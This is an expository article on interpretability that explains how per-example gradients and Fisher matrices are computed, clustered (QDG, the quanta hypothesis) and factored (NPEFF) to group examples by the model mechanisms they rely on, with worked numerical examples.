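# Explaining a model's behaviour on groups of examples by decomposing gradients and Fisher matrices

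## What do gradients and Fisher matrices say about a model's behaviour on one example?

Interpretability researchers, who study how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs, decompose gradients and Fisher matrices to find which inputs a network handles in the same way. For each of many thousands of inputs, they compute how the network's prediction would respond to small changes in its parameters, the numbers set during training. They then look for patterns that recur across inputs. Each pattern pairs a direction of change in the parameters with the group of inputs that are sensitive to it. In *Uncovering Language Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization*, Matena and Raffel (2023) found such groups in a small language model without specifying them beforehand. One group contained phrases of mild disappointment from film reviews, and another contained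 questions about the year somebody died.

The internal numbers are the network's parameters, or weights. Training sets their values, which then stay fixed. *Deep Learning and Geometric Deep Learning* (Fioresi and Zanchetta, 2023) lists typical image classifiers with between 1 and 27 million parameters; large language models have billions. Given an input x, the network computes a score for every possible answer. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The probabilities of all the answers y make up the predictive distribution, p(y|x). The answers might be "positive" and "negative" for a classifier of film reviews, while for a language model they are all the tokens (words or pieces of words) that could come next, usually tens of thousands.

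The per-example gradient g(y) is a vector with one entry per parameter. Each entry is the rate at which log p(y|x), the log-probability the model gives to answer y on example x, rises as that parameter increases and the others stay fixed. If the parameters change by a small vector δ, log p(y|x) changes by roughly g(y)·δ. The usual training loss on an example is minus the log-probability of the correct answer, so its gradient is −g(y) for that answer. Each possible answer has its own gradient, so a network that chooses among ten answers has ten gradients for every example.

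### The Fisher matrix

To describe how the whole distribution responds, we need a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The standard choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions p and q, it is the average of log(p(y)/q(y)) over answers y, weighted by their probabilities under p. It is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise.

The per-example Fisher matrix combines the gradients for all answers, and weights each by the probability that the model itself gives to the answer:

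F(x) = Σ p(y|x) g(y) g(y)ᵀ, summed over all answers y.

The product g(y) g(y)ᵀ is a square table whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th entry of g(y) times the j-th. A model with n parameters therefore has a Fisher matrix of n × n entries for each example. Its value for interpretability comes from its relation to the KL divergence. For a small parameter change δ,

KL(old predictions ‖ new predictions) ≈ ½ δᵀF(x)δ.

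The relation comes from expanding the divergence in powers of δ. The linear term contains the average gradient over the model's own predictions, which is zero because the probabilities always sum to one. The quadratic term contains the average second derivative of −log p(y|x), which equals F(x) when the average is taken under the model's own distribution. The remaining terms are of third order or higher in δ, as Martens (2014) sets out in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*.

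The quantity δᵀF(x)δ is also the average of (g(y)·δ)², the mean squared change in log-probability. Squaring removes the sign, so δ and −δ get the same value. The Fisher matrix therefore measures how far the predictions move, but not which answers become more likely.

### An example with two parameters

Suppose a logistic model with two weights, w₁ and w₂, answers "yes" or "no". It computes the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and converts it into a probability of "yes", p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)). Suppose also that the input is x = (1, 2) and the weights give p = 0.9, which corresponds to a score of about 2.197.

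The gradient for "yes" is (1 − p)x = (0.1, 0.2). The gradient for "no" is −px = (−0.9, −1.8), much longer and in the opposite direction. Weighting their outer products by 0.9 and 0.1 gives

F = (0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9²) xxᵀ = 0.09 xxᵀ,

a matrix with rows (0.09, 0.18) and (0.18, 0.36).

Raising the first weight by 0.1 and leaving the second alone gives δ = (0.1, 0). The formula then gives ½ × 0.1² × 0.09 = 0.00045. Computing the divergence directly from the old probability of 0.9 and the new one of 0.9086 gives 0.000438, so the approximation is about 3% too high. The same increase in the second weight has four times the effect, 0.0018, because the second input is twice as large. The change δ = (0.2, −0.1) has no effect, because the two weight changes cancel in the score.

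The factor 0.09 is p(1 − p), which depends strongly on the model's confidence. It is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0099 at p = 0.99, and it tends to zero as p approaches one. *Beyond Softmax* (2025) derives the Fisher matrix with respect to the scores for softmax probabilities, which covers cases with more than two answers. Its diagonal entries are pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and its other entries are −pᵢpⱼ, so they all approach zero when one answer takes nearly all the probability. A small Fisher matrix is poor evidence that a parameter is unimportant. The weights in the example contribute to the scores in the same way at p = 0.99 as at p = 0.9, but at p = 0.99 a small change to them barely changes the prediction.

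### Why the matrix has low rank

In the example, F is a multiple of xxᵀ, so only one direction in the two-dimensional parameter space affects the prediction. The rank of F is the number of independent directions that affect the prediction, which is one here.

In general, the rank of the Fisher matrix for one example is lower than the number of possible answers, however many parameters the model has. This is because the parameters affect the predictions only through the scores. Martens expresses this as F = JᵀSJ, where S is the Fisher matrix of the scores and J contains the rate at which each score changes with each parameter. With K answers, S has K rows and columns, but its rank is at most K − 1 because adding the same number to every score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Fioresi and Zanchetta give a size of 1.7 million weights for one architecture trained on a ten-class image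 dataset. For each image, a network of that size has a Fisher matrix with nearly three trillion entries but a rank of at most nine.

The matrix can therefore be stored in a far smaller form. Matena and Raffel write it as F = GᵀG, where each row of G is the gradient for one answer times the square root of that answer's probability. The bound on the rank is much looser for a language model's full vocabulary, where K is in the tens of thousands, but a few directions still dominate in practice. On a set of trivia questions, with every token in the vocabulary as a possible answer, they found that the eigenvalues, which measure the strength of each direction, dropped off quickly.

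### The true and the empirical Fisher

Many programs said to compute the Fisher matrix instead compute the empirical Fisher, which is the outer product of the gradient for the one label recorded in the dataset. *Complete-SVD* (2026), a paper on compressing language models, describes this as replacing the model's distribution with one that puts all its weight on the correct label, and justifies the choice by arguing that this label matters most for the loss. The empirical Fisher takes little extra compute because training has to compute that gradient anyway.

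In the logistic example both matrices are multiples of xxᵀ, so it is easy to compare them by the factor in front.

| Probability of "yes" | True Fisher | Empirical Fisher, label "yes" | Empirical Fisher, label "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 |

At p = 0.9, the empirical Fisher is one ninth of the true Fisher if the label agrees with the prediction and nine times the true Fisher if it does not.

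Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, make the fullest case against substituting the empirical Fisher for the true one. The empirical Fisher is not a sampling estimate of the true Fisher, because its labels come from the data and not from the model's predictive distribution. Defenders of the substitution argue that the two matrices converge once the model fits well, but Kunstner and colleagues show that this requires a model that can reproduce the true distribution of labels and enough data for the model's capacity. Large networks tend to fail the second condition because they can fit their training data almost perfectly. Every individual gradient then approaches zero, and so does the empirical Fisher, although the loss surface generally remains curved. High accuracy doesn't guarantee a good approximation either.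 In their logistic regression experiments, the empirical Fisher was badly wrong for misspecified models that classified at least 85% of cases correctly, but close to the true Fisher for a well-specified model that classified 73% correctly.

They were writing about optimisation, where the matrix is summed over a dataset and used to rescale training steps. Later tests support their criticism in that setting, though the size of the effect varies. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *An Improved Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, traced much of the problem to a bias towards examples that the model already fits well, and confirmed this while fine-tuning language and vision models. Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, compared versions of the matrix in a method that protects old skills while a network learns new ones.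 On the harder of two image benchmarks, final accuracy was 84.9% with the exact Fisher, 83.3% with the empirical Fisher and 69.5% without any protection. On the easier benchmark, the exact and empirical versions performed equally well.

Averaging over a dataset can correct the empirical Fisher. If "yes" is the right label for nine in ten of the inputs that get p = 0.9, the weighted mean of the factors 0.01 and 0.81 is exactly 0.09, the factor in the true Fisher. A single example can't be corrected this way. However, an error in overall size does little harm here, because Matena and Raffel rescale all their matrices to a common size before comparing them. With two possible answers, the rescaled matrices are identical whichever label is used.

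With three possible answers, an empirical Fisher built from one answer can miss a change that the true Fisher captures. Suppose a model gives its answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a parameter change raises the second answer's score by 0.1 and lowers the third's by 0.3. The probabilities become roughly 0.597, 0.330 and 0.074. The gradient of the top answer's log-probability, multiplied by this change, is zero, so an empirical Fisher built from that answer estimates no effect. The true Fisher gives an estimate of 0.006, close to the actual divergence of 0.0056. This example illustrates Matena and Raffel's objection that a single gradient captures only a small part of a model's behaviour. That part shrinks as the number of plausible answers grows.

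Kunstner and colleagues note that drawing one label at random from the model's own predictions gives an unbiased estimate of the true Fisher, using no more computation than the empirical Fisher. For one example, though, a single draw again gives a single gradient, so that estimate has the same limitation.

### The assumption behind the methods

The Fisher matrix by itself describes only sensitivity. To draw conclusions from it about how a model works, all the methods assume that examples processed by the same part of a model are sensitive to the same parameters. Michaud and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that if a network uses the same internal module for two predictions, the gradients for that module's parameters may be nonzero and similar on both, while the gradients for modules that play no role are near zero. If the network uses different modules,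 the gradients may not overlap. They therefore use similar gradients as a proxy for similar mechanisms, though they call it crude. Matena and Raffel make a stronger claim about Fisher matrices. They say that a parameter change affects the prediction on an example if and only if it disrupts a module the model uses for that example, so the matrix reflects which modules were used.

The "if and only if" is too strong as a general rule. As the table above shows, a module can be essential to a very confident prediction yet show little sensitivity. If two modules do the same job, damaging one might also change little. Conversely, two examples can share sensitivities merely because the model predicts the same thing for both, since the weights that feed directly into an answer's score affect that answer's probability whatever computation came before.

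In these methods, the "part of a model" that examples share is a direction in parameter space, meaning a particular combination of changes to many weights at once. It need not correspond to a layer or any other block of weights. For example, give the logistic model a second input, x = (2, −1), and again let p be 0.9. The model uses the same two weights for both inputs, but the two Fisher matrices have perpendicular directions. The change δ = (0.2, −0.1), which left the first prediction untouched, shifts the second by a KL divergence of about 0.01.

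Factoring a set of matrices means finding a short list of such directions from which all the matrices can be rebuilt. Suppose three examples have the Fisher matrices 2aaᵀ, 3bbᵀ and aaᵀ + bbᵀ, for two vectors a and b. The two vectors and three pairs of numbers, (2, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1), are enough to rebuild all three matrices. Each vector is called a component, and each number is a coefficient that measures how strongly a component is present in one example. The third example contains both components, which sorting each example into a single group could not show. Real matrices don't factor exactly, so a method such as Matena and Raffel's NPEFF looks for the components and coefficients that best approximate them, over tens of thousands of examples. The components are unlabelled, so a researcher who wants to know what one represents has to read the examples where its coefficient is largest.

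## Can examples be grouped by the part of the model they use?

Before Matena and Raffel decomposed Fisher matrices, other researchers used a simpler method, gradient clustering, which assigns each example to exactly one group of examples with similar gradients. If the model processes examples with similar gradients in similar ways, each group should contain the examples that depend on one part of the model.

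*Outlier-Robust Group Inference via Gradient Space Clustering* (2022) used an early version of this method for a different purpose, to find unlabelled groups and outliers in a dataset. The paper explains the choice of gradients with a logistic model like the one in the previous section. In that model, the gradient is the input's features multiplied by the model's error, so two similar inputs have different gradients if the model does well on one and badly on the other.

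In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud and colleagues used gradient clustering to look for the separate skills that language models have under the team's quanta hypothesis.

### The quanta hypothesis

As language models grow, their average loss falls smoothly, following a power law in the number of parameters, but particular abilities often appear suddenly at some size. To explain both, Michaud and colleagues proposed that models learn indivisible modules called quanta, each of which supplies a basic skill, such as retrieving a fact or implementing an algorithm. A model has either learned a given quantum or it hasn't, and it learns the most useful ones first.

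They also assumed that the k-th most used quantum helps with a share of examples proportional to k^−(α+1), for some positive number α. A model that has learned the first n quanta still does badly on the examples that need later ones, whose total share is roughly proportional to n^−α. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the model's size N, and the loss above its minimum falls as N^−α. The average loss falls smoothly because it combines many small jumps.

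They tested this mechanism on an artificial task with 500 subtasks, each of which was to determine whether three particular bits contained an odd or even number of ones. The networks learned each subtask abruptly, generally starting with the common ones, while the average loss fell smoothly. The mechanism can therefore work on data designed for it, but natural text may not have the same structure.

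The derivation assumes that each prediction depends on at most one quantum. Michaud and colleagues call such predictions monogenic, by analogy with traits that depend on a single gene, and call predictions that depend on several quanta polygenic. They looked for both kinds in Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes trained on the Pile, a large text collection. The loss on some tokens dropped sharply at one model size, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes, which suggests that most predictions are polygenic. They acknowledge that without several training runs at each size, a sharp drop could be noise. Gradual improvement might also mean that learning isn't discrete at all.

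### Quanta Discovery from Gradients

Their clustering method, Quanta Discovery from Gradients (QDG), has five steps:

1. Choose a set of examples, each consisting of a token and the text before it.
2. Compute the gradient of the model's loss on each token.
3. Divide each gradient by its length, so that only its direction matters.
4. For every pair of examples, take the dot product c of the two gradients and convert it into an angular similarity, 1 − arccos(c)/π.
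5. Group the examples by spectral clustering on the table of similarities.

The angular similarity is 1 for gradients that point the same way, 0.5 for perpendicular gradients and 0 for opposite ones. Two gradients at an angle of 60 degrees score 0.67. Spectral clustering treats the examples as a network in which more similar examples have stronger links. It uses the eigenvectors of a matrix built from those links to give each example a short list of coordinates, which places strongly linked examples close together. An ordinary clustering algorithm then divides these points into clusters, and the researcher has to choose how many.

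Michaud and colleagues ran QDG on the smallest Pythia model they studied, which has 19 million parameters, not counting the embedding weights that convert tokens into vectors and back. They took 10,000 tokens from the Pile's test set and set the number of clusters to 400, for an average of 25 tokens each. Computing the similarities took a few hours on one GPU.

They kept only tokens on which the loss was below 0.1 nats, meaning the model gave the correct token a probability of at least 90%. They did this partly because examples can't be grouped by mechanism if the model has no mechanism for getting them right, and partly because they suspected that very confident predictions were more likely to be monogenic. They also dropped tokens that the model could copy from a repeated phrase earlier in the text, because such tokens are common and QDG had trouble grouping them in early trials.

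The gradients did not include the embedding weights, partly because these may reflect the input and output tokens more than the computation between them. Leaving them out doesn't fully remove the influence of a shared output, because the gradients for all the earlier layers also depend on the token scores.

### What the clusters contained

Many of the clusters made sense to a reader, though not all did. In one, the model continued a numerical sequence, and the correct number differed between examples, so a shared output can't explain that cluster. Most clusters did involve a single predicted token. Michaud and colleagues read them and judged that the examples usually shared a reason for the prediction as well as an answer, but they gave no figure for how often.

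QDG also produced clusters for a 33-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories. One cluster consisted of the word "time" after "Once upon a", and another of commas after phrases such as "One day". A more interesting cluster involved choosing a noun that the story had mentioned earlier.

Michaud and colleagues used the cluster sizes to test the theory against natural text. Across six Pythia models, loss fell as a power of model size with an exponent α of about 0.083, so doubling a model's size reduced its loss by about 6%. Under the theory, a log-log plot of quantum frequency against rank should then have a slope of about −1.08. They ran the clustering with many numbers of clusters and measured a slope of about −1.24 along the outer edge of the resulting curves, between ranks 100 and 1,000.

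They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the prediction but also with very different ones. Slopes from −1.04 to −1.44 correspond to values of α from 0.04 to 0.44, or a fall in loss of 3% to 26% for each doubling in size. On the artificial task, where they had set the true slope to −1.4, QDG gave about −1.1. The cluster sizes are therefore weak evidence for the quanta hypothesis. The clusters can still be useful if the hypothesis is wrong, because their usefulness only requires that examples with similar gradients have something in common inside the model.

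### From clusters to circuits

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used clusters of examples to find behaviours, then studied the circuits behind them. A circuit is a small part of a network that accounts for a particular behaviour. Researchers had usually chosen the behaviour themselves and written examples of it, so they could only study behaviours they had already thought of.

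They worked with Pythia-70M, the model that Michaud and colleagues had used (the 70 million parameters include the embeddings). They clustered examples in several ways, some based on gradients and others on activations, the values that the model computes while processing an input. For gradients, they increased the number of examples to 100,000. Spectral clustering was infeasible at that size because the similarity table would have had ten billion entries, so they used k-means clustering, which assigns each example to the nearest of a fixed number of centres. They also shortened each gradient to 30,000 numbers with a random projection, which adds and subtracts randomly chosen entries and roughly preserves the similarities between vectors.

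To find the circuit for a cluster, they used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to break activations into features that people can often interpret. They estimated how much the prediction would change if they set each feature to zero, and kept the features with large effects. This produced thousands of circuits without anyone specifying a behaviour in advance.

The circuits also revealed several mechanisms in each of two clusters that had appeared to have only one. In one cluster, the model predicted "to" before a verb, using one mechanism for phrases like "They were excited to" and another for phrases like "They asked us to". In the other, the model continued sequences, partly through features that increment numbers in general and partly through narrow ones that respond to a specific repeated pattern, such as a "3" that earlier followed the same letter. A cluster with an obvious theme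 can therefore contain different mechanisms. Because the pipeline mixed gradients and activations, this finding is about clustering in general. Marks and colleagues describe evaluating such clusters as an open problem.

### Larger collections of examples

The largest related study, *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026), uses a different measure of sensitivity instead of gradients. It grouped 780,000 tokens from the Pile by their "susceptibilities" in a 14-million-parameter Pythia model. The researchers repeatedly made small random changes to the trained weights. For each attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, they measured how fluctuations tied to that head varied with the loss on a token. This gives each token one number per head, far fewer than a gradient contains.

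They found 510 interpretable clusters, including exponents in mathematical expressions, contractions such as "'m" and "'ve", and words that start sentences. Half of them matched a sparse autoencoder feature in Pythia-70M, and the clusters remained coherent in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. This agreement makes it unlikely that the clusters are accidents of one model or method, but it doesn't show that each token has only one cause. Gordon and colleagues propose that every token reflects a mixture of patterns in the data, and that a cluster forms when one pattern dominates.

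Other researchers have used gradient clustering to organise training data, as in *GradientSpace* (2025) and *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling* (2025).

### Revisions to the quanta picture

The quanta hypothesis is still used as a theory of scaling. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) derives a formula from it for how loss depends jointly on model size and the amount of unique data. Most of the criticism concerns the assumption that quanta are independent, which Michaud and colleagues had also doubted. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the assumption leaves out how skills build on one another, and that the quanta found by clustering often don't correspond to interpretable skills.

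Treating skills as independent causes problems in modelling the order in which they are learned. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the original model usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps. Michaud and colleagues had already seen this in their artificial task, where they predicted an exponent of 0.29 and measured 0.45. The newer paper proposes a "Domino" model, in which some skills start to develop once others are complete, and finds that it matches published scaling results more closely.

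Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, keep the discrete units but let one depend on another. They propose that a network learns a quantum sooner if more examples need it, and also if the quanta it already has make the new one easier to learn. They tested this on artificial tasks, including composite tasks that use the answer to another task. When the composite task appeared 1.1 times as often as its component, the network learned the component first. When it appeared five times as often, the network mostly learned the composite task first, apparently by a more direct route. A network can therefore develop different internal parts for the same task depending on its training data, so a list of quanta describes a particular trained model more than it describes the task.

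Minniti and colleagues also produced a clear case of a polygenic prediction. They trained a network on tasks that each combined a private computation with one shared by all the tasks. On one task, the loss fell to half a bit when the network learned the private part, stayed there, and then fell again when it learned the shared part.

### One group and one outcome

A clustering method has to group such a task either with the examples that need the same private computation or with those that need the shared one. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) shows how this can hide a skill. The paper trained a small model to add three-digit numbers, which requires a skill for each digit of the answer and another for carrying. Grouping tokens by their loss throughout training recovered the digits, but no cluster had more than 51% carries. Carrying became visible only after the paper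 split the changes in loss along separate directions in parameter space.

The other limit is that the loss gradient describes only the correct answer. In the logistic model, the gradients for "yes" and "no" point in opposite directions, so QDG would give the two cases an angular similarity of 0, the lowest possible value, even though the input, weights and prediction are identical. Matena and Raffel, who later used gradient clustering as a baseline for NPEFF, also point out that a text with several plausible continuations involves at least one factor for each continuation.

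Restricting the examples to confident, correct predictions makes both problems milder, since one answer then has nearly all the probability and there may be fewer factors behind it. But the next token is easiest to predict when grammar, punctuation or a stock phrase almost forces it, so these behaviours fill the clusters. Matena and Raffel argue that the restriction biases the results heavily towards simple linguistic behaviours and rules out more complex tasks. In Michaud and colleagues' own measurements, tokens with almost no loss were by far the most common in the Pile, but they contributed very little to the average loss. Most of it came from tokens with losses of around 5 to 10 bits, which the restriction excludes. At 5 bits, the model gives the correct token a probability of only about 3%.

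## How are Fisher matrices split into shared components?

Gradient clustering assigns each example to one group, and each gradient reflects only one answer. Matena and Raffel developed Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization (NPEFF) to avoid both restrictions. It decomposes Fisher matrices and allows an example to contain several components in different amounts. The first version appeared in 2023, and they published a substantially revised method in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026.

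### Preparing the matrices

The researcher first chooses which of the model's possible outputs to analyse, because the components can describe only behaviour that involves those outputs. To study how a language model judges film reviews, Matena and Raffel put each review into a prompt that ended in "Sentiment:" and took the probabilities of the first tokens of "Negative" and "Positive". They rescaled these two probabilities to sum to one and ignored the rest of the vocabulary. For trivia questions, they kept the whole vocabulary.

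NPEFF works with the factored form F = GᵀG, where G has one row per answer. It divides F by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so that every example's matrix has a norm of 1. The logistic model from earlier, with x = (1, 2) and p = 0.9, has the matrix 0.09 xxᵀ, whose norm is 0.45. Dividing by 0.45 gives a matrix with rows (0.2, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.8). At p = 0.99 the scaled matrix is the same. The norm is easy to compute because GGᵀ has the same norm as GᵀG but only one row and one column per answer.

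Without this scaling, early runs produced components devoted to outliers. Matena and Raffel suspect that outliers have unusually large matrices, which dominate a squared error. With scaling, NPEFF also doesn't need to exclude predictions for being too confident or too uncertain. The drawback is that a nearly certain prediction, whose Fisher matrix is close to zero, counts as much as one that a small change in the weights could overturn.

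### The objective

NPEFF looks for the coefficients W and vectors h that minimise

Σᵢ ‖Fᵢ − Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ hⱼhⱼᵀ‖², subject to Wᵢⱼ ≥ 0.

Here i indexes the examples, j indexes the components, and the double bars denote the Frobenius norm. Each hⱼ is a vector with one entry per parameter, and Wᵢⱼ is the coefficient of component j in example i. The researcher sets the number of components.

Matena and Raffel call hⱼ a pseudo-Fisher vector because hⱼhⱼᵀ can stand in for a Fisher matrix in the formula for the KL divergence. If αᵢ is the norm of example i's matrix before scaling, a small parameter change δ shifts the predictions by

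KL ≈ ½ αᵢ Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ (hⱼ·δ)².

Each component thus contributes separately to the predicted shift. Its contribution is large if the example has a high coefficient for the component and δ points along or directly against hⱼ.

### An example with three inputs

Suppose a model has two weights, and the table shows the scaled Fisher matrices for three inputs, A, B and C. Here, diag(a, b) is the matrix with a and b on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

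| Input | Fisher matrix | Coefficient for h₁ = (1, 0) | Coefficient for h₂ = (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | diag(1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| B | diag(0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| C | diag(1, 1)/√2 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The model's prediction depends only on the first weight for A, only on the second for B, and equally on both for C. Two components reproduce all three matrices exactly. A clustering method with two groups must put C with A or B, although C is equally similar to both. Giving C its own group would hide what it has in common with A and B.

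If α is 1 for every input, raising the first weight by 0.1 gives a predicted KL divergence of 0.005 for A, zero for B and 0.0035 for C.

C's matrix has rank two, so the model must have at least three possible answers. With only two answers, every Fisher matrix has rank one, which limits how well NPEFF can represent mixtures (see the discussion of G-NPEFF below).

### Why the coefficients are non-negative and the components have rank one

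Without these constraints, other pairs of components, such as diag(1, 1) and diag(1, −1), would fit the three matrices equally well. A's matrix is half the first component plus half the second, and B's is half the first minus half the second. This pair is hard to interpret because it represents B's sensitivity to the second weight as a sensitivity to both weights with part of it subtracted. Either constraint alone would rule out the pair, since both components have rank two and B needs a negative coefficient.

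Non-negativity suits the KL formula, in which each component adds to the predicted shift and can't cancel another. It also ensures that the predicted divergence, like a real one, is never negative.

Non-negative matrix factorisation has long used the same constraint. It approximates a table of non-negative numbers as the product of two smaller non-negative tables. *The Why and How of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Gillis, 2014) illustrates the method with 2,429 photographs of faces and 49 basis images. Because the method can only add basis images together, they end up showing parts of faces, such as eyes, noses and lips. When applied to word counts, the method finds topics and the share of each topic in each document. NPEFF treats examples much like documents and components much like topics.

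Gillis also explains why such methods tend to produce many zeros without an explicit penalty on nonzero coefficients. At a solution, each coefficient is zero or a small change in it would not affect the error to first order. Coefficients that would otherwise go negative stop at zero. These zeros help a reader of NPEFF components, because an example with a few nonzero coefficients is easier to interpret than one with hundreds.

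The rank-one constraint limits each component to a single direction in parameter space. A higher-rank component could combine several unrelated directions, and the researcher would not know which one to change to test the component. Storing a rank-one component also takes only n numbers, compared with n² for a full matrix.

### Does the data determine the components?

If different sets of components fit equally well, a researcher who interprets one set may be describing an arbitrary choice. This would happen in the example if C were the only input. Its matrix is an equal mixture of (1, 0) and (0, 1), but also of (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, or any other two perpendicular directions of equal length. Adding A or B removes the ambiguity, because the components then have to fit examples that mix them in different proportions.

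Mathematicians have studied this problem for a family of decompositions called INDSCAL, short for "individual differences in multidimensional scaling". INDSCAL writes each matrix in a stack of symmetric matrices as a weighted sum of the same rank-one matrices, which is the form that NPEFF uses. In 2023, Matena and Raffel described their decomposition as new to the best of their knowledge, but the 2026 version of their paper relates it to INDSCAL. *Generic uniqueness conditions for the canonical polyadic decomposition and INDSCAL* (Domanov and De Lathauwer, 2014) traces the model to Carroll and Chang, who applied it to matrices of distances. Engineers now use it to separate mixed signals, with covariance matrices in place of the distance matrices.

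One of the results that Domanov and De Lathauwer review says that the components are unique for almost all INDSCAL tensors with R components if

R ≤ min(I, R) + ½ min(K, R) − 1,

where I is the number of rows in each matrix and K is the number of matrices. "Almost all" means that exceptions have probability zero if the components and coefficients come from continuous random distributions. With two weights and two components, the right-hand side is 1.5 for one input, so the condition fails, and 2 for two or more inputs, so it holds. In one comparison, Matena and Raffel used 40,000 examples, 256 components and matrices with 8,192 rows after compression. The bound is then 383, comfortably above 256.

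The theorem doesn't guarantee that NPEFF finds the same components every time, because it applies to matrices that the components reproduce exactly, and NPEFF only approximates its matrices. The search can also stop at a solution that isn't the best one. In practice, different random starts give somewhat different components.

Even a unique decomposition does not determine the length or sign of each vector. *Numerical Optimization for Symmetric Tensor Decomposition* (Kolda, 2014) describes the length problem for a related decomposition. In the example, replacing h₁ with (2, 0) and dividing its coefficients by four leaves the Fisher matrices unchanged. A researcher can therefore rank examples within a component by their coefficients, but can compare coefficients between components only after giving the vectors a common length, as Kolda does. Replacing hⱼ with −hⱼ also leaves the matrices unchanged,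 so the decomposition identifies a line in parameter space but not which way to move along it.

### How NPEFF learns the components

NPEFF alternates between improving the coefficients while the vectors stay fixed and improving the vectors while the coefficients stay fixed. For the coefficients, it uses the multiplicative rule from non-negative matrix factorisation:

Wᵢⱼ ← Wᵢⱼ × Nᵢⱼ / Dᵢⱼ, with Nᵢⱼ = hⱼᵀFᵢhⱼ and Dᵢⱼ = Σₖ Wᵢₖ(hₖ·hⱼ)².

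N is the sensitivity of the example's actual matrix along hⱼ, and D is the sensitivity of the current approximation in that direction. The update raises the coefficient if the approximation is too small in that direction and lowers it if the approximation is too large. Because the update multiplies the coefficient by a ratio of non-negative numbers, the coefficient never becomes negative. For input C, suppose the coefficient for h₁ starts at 0.5. N is 0.71 and D is 0.5, so one update gives the right answer, 0.71. When components are not perpendicular, their coefficients affect one another, so more updates are needed.

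For the vectors, NPEFF uses gradient descent with a fixed step size η:

hⱼ ← hⱼ + 4η Σᵢ WᵢⱼRᵢhⱼ,

where Rᵢ is the part of Fᵢ that the current components fail to reproduce. Suppose the only matrix is diag(1, 0), with one component h = (0.8, 0.6) and a coefficient of 1. The squared error is 0.72. With η = 0.05, one step changes h to (0.8, 0.48), which is closer to the correct direction, and the error falls to 0.48.

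Neither step needs an n × n matrix. The term hⱼᵀFᵢhⱼ is the squared length of Gᵢhⱼ, because Fᵢ = GᵢᵀGᵢ, and computing Gᵢhⱼ takes one dot product per row of Gᵢ. The rest of the computation needs only dot products between pairs of components and weighted sums of vectors.

Matena and Raffel start with random coefficients between 0 and 1 and random vectors. In their main experiments, they freeze the coefficients and train only the vectors for 1,000 steps, then alternate between updating the two for 3,000 steps. They found the vector-only stage crucial. If the vectors still fit poorly when the coefficients start updating, the multiplicative rule can drive coefficients to exactly zero, where further multiplication can't change them.

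A coefficient can fall almost to zero in one step. For the same matrix diag(1, 0), an untrained component h = (0.1, 1) and a coefficient of 0.5, N is 0.01 and D is 0.51, so one update lowers the coefficient to about 0.01. That is the best coefficient for such a badly placed vector, but the vector's update is proportional to the coefficient, so this example now has almost no influence on where the vector moves. Such drops are likely at the start because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is nearly perpendicular to almost any given direction. Gillis describes a different remedy for ordinary non-negative factorisation, which resets a zero to a small positive number whenever raising it would reduce the error.

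Matena and Raffel argue informally that the procedure converges. The W update never increases the error, a small enough step in h shouldn't increase it either, and the error can't fall below zero. They don't prove convergence, and even a proof would not show that the result is the best possible. Non-negative matrix factorisation is already NP-hard in general, meaning that nobody knows an efficient algorithm that solves every case, so researchers rely on methods that improve a starting guess.

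Once the vectors are trained, the W update alone can assign coefficients to new examples, so a researcher can write a sentence, change a word and see which coefficients change.

### Reducing the number of answers

The main obstacle is the size of G. SmolLM2-360M, the language model that Matena and Raffel mainly studied, has 360 million parameters. G would have a row of 360 million numbers for each of the tens of thousands of possible next tokens, and computing each row takes roughly one backward pass through the model.

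Matena and Raffel reduce the number of rows by combining answers at random before they compute any gradients. They multiply each answer's log-probability by the square root of its probability, treated as a constant, and then form a small number of random combinations of the results. The gradients of these combinations are the rows of AG, where A is a random matrix chosen so that AᵀA is close to the identity matrix. Therefore

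(AG)ᵀ(AG) = GᵀAᵀAG ≈ GᵀG = F.

The logistic model with p = 0.9, whose Fisher matrix is 0.09 xxᵀ, shows why this works. The two rows of its G, for "yes" and "no", are roughly 0.095x and −0.285x. A single combination with random signs either adds them, giving 0.036 xxᵀ, or subtracts one from the other, giving 0.144 xxᵀ. The average is the Fisher matrix, 0.09 xxᵀ. Sampling one answer from the model's predictions also gives the right average, but the factor multiplying xxᵀ varies more, since it is either 0.01 or 0.81.

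To see how many combinations are necessary, Matena and Raffel ran NPEFF on TriviaQA with 1, 4, 16 and 64 of them. They compared the resulting decompositions by matching each component to its nearest counterpart and averaging the cosine similarity of their coefficients, so identical decompositions would score 1. Compared with the version using 64 combinations, the version using 1 scored 0.51, the version using 4 scored 0.67 and the version using 16 scored 0.79. Two runs with 64 combinations but different random starts scored 0.88 against each other. The score of 0.51 is far below that, so random variation alone doesn't explain the difference, though Matena and Raffel regard even the version with one combination as fairly similar.

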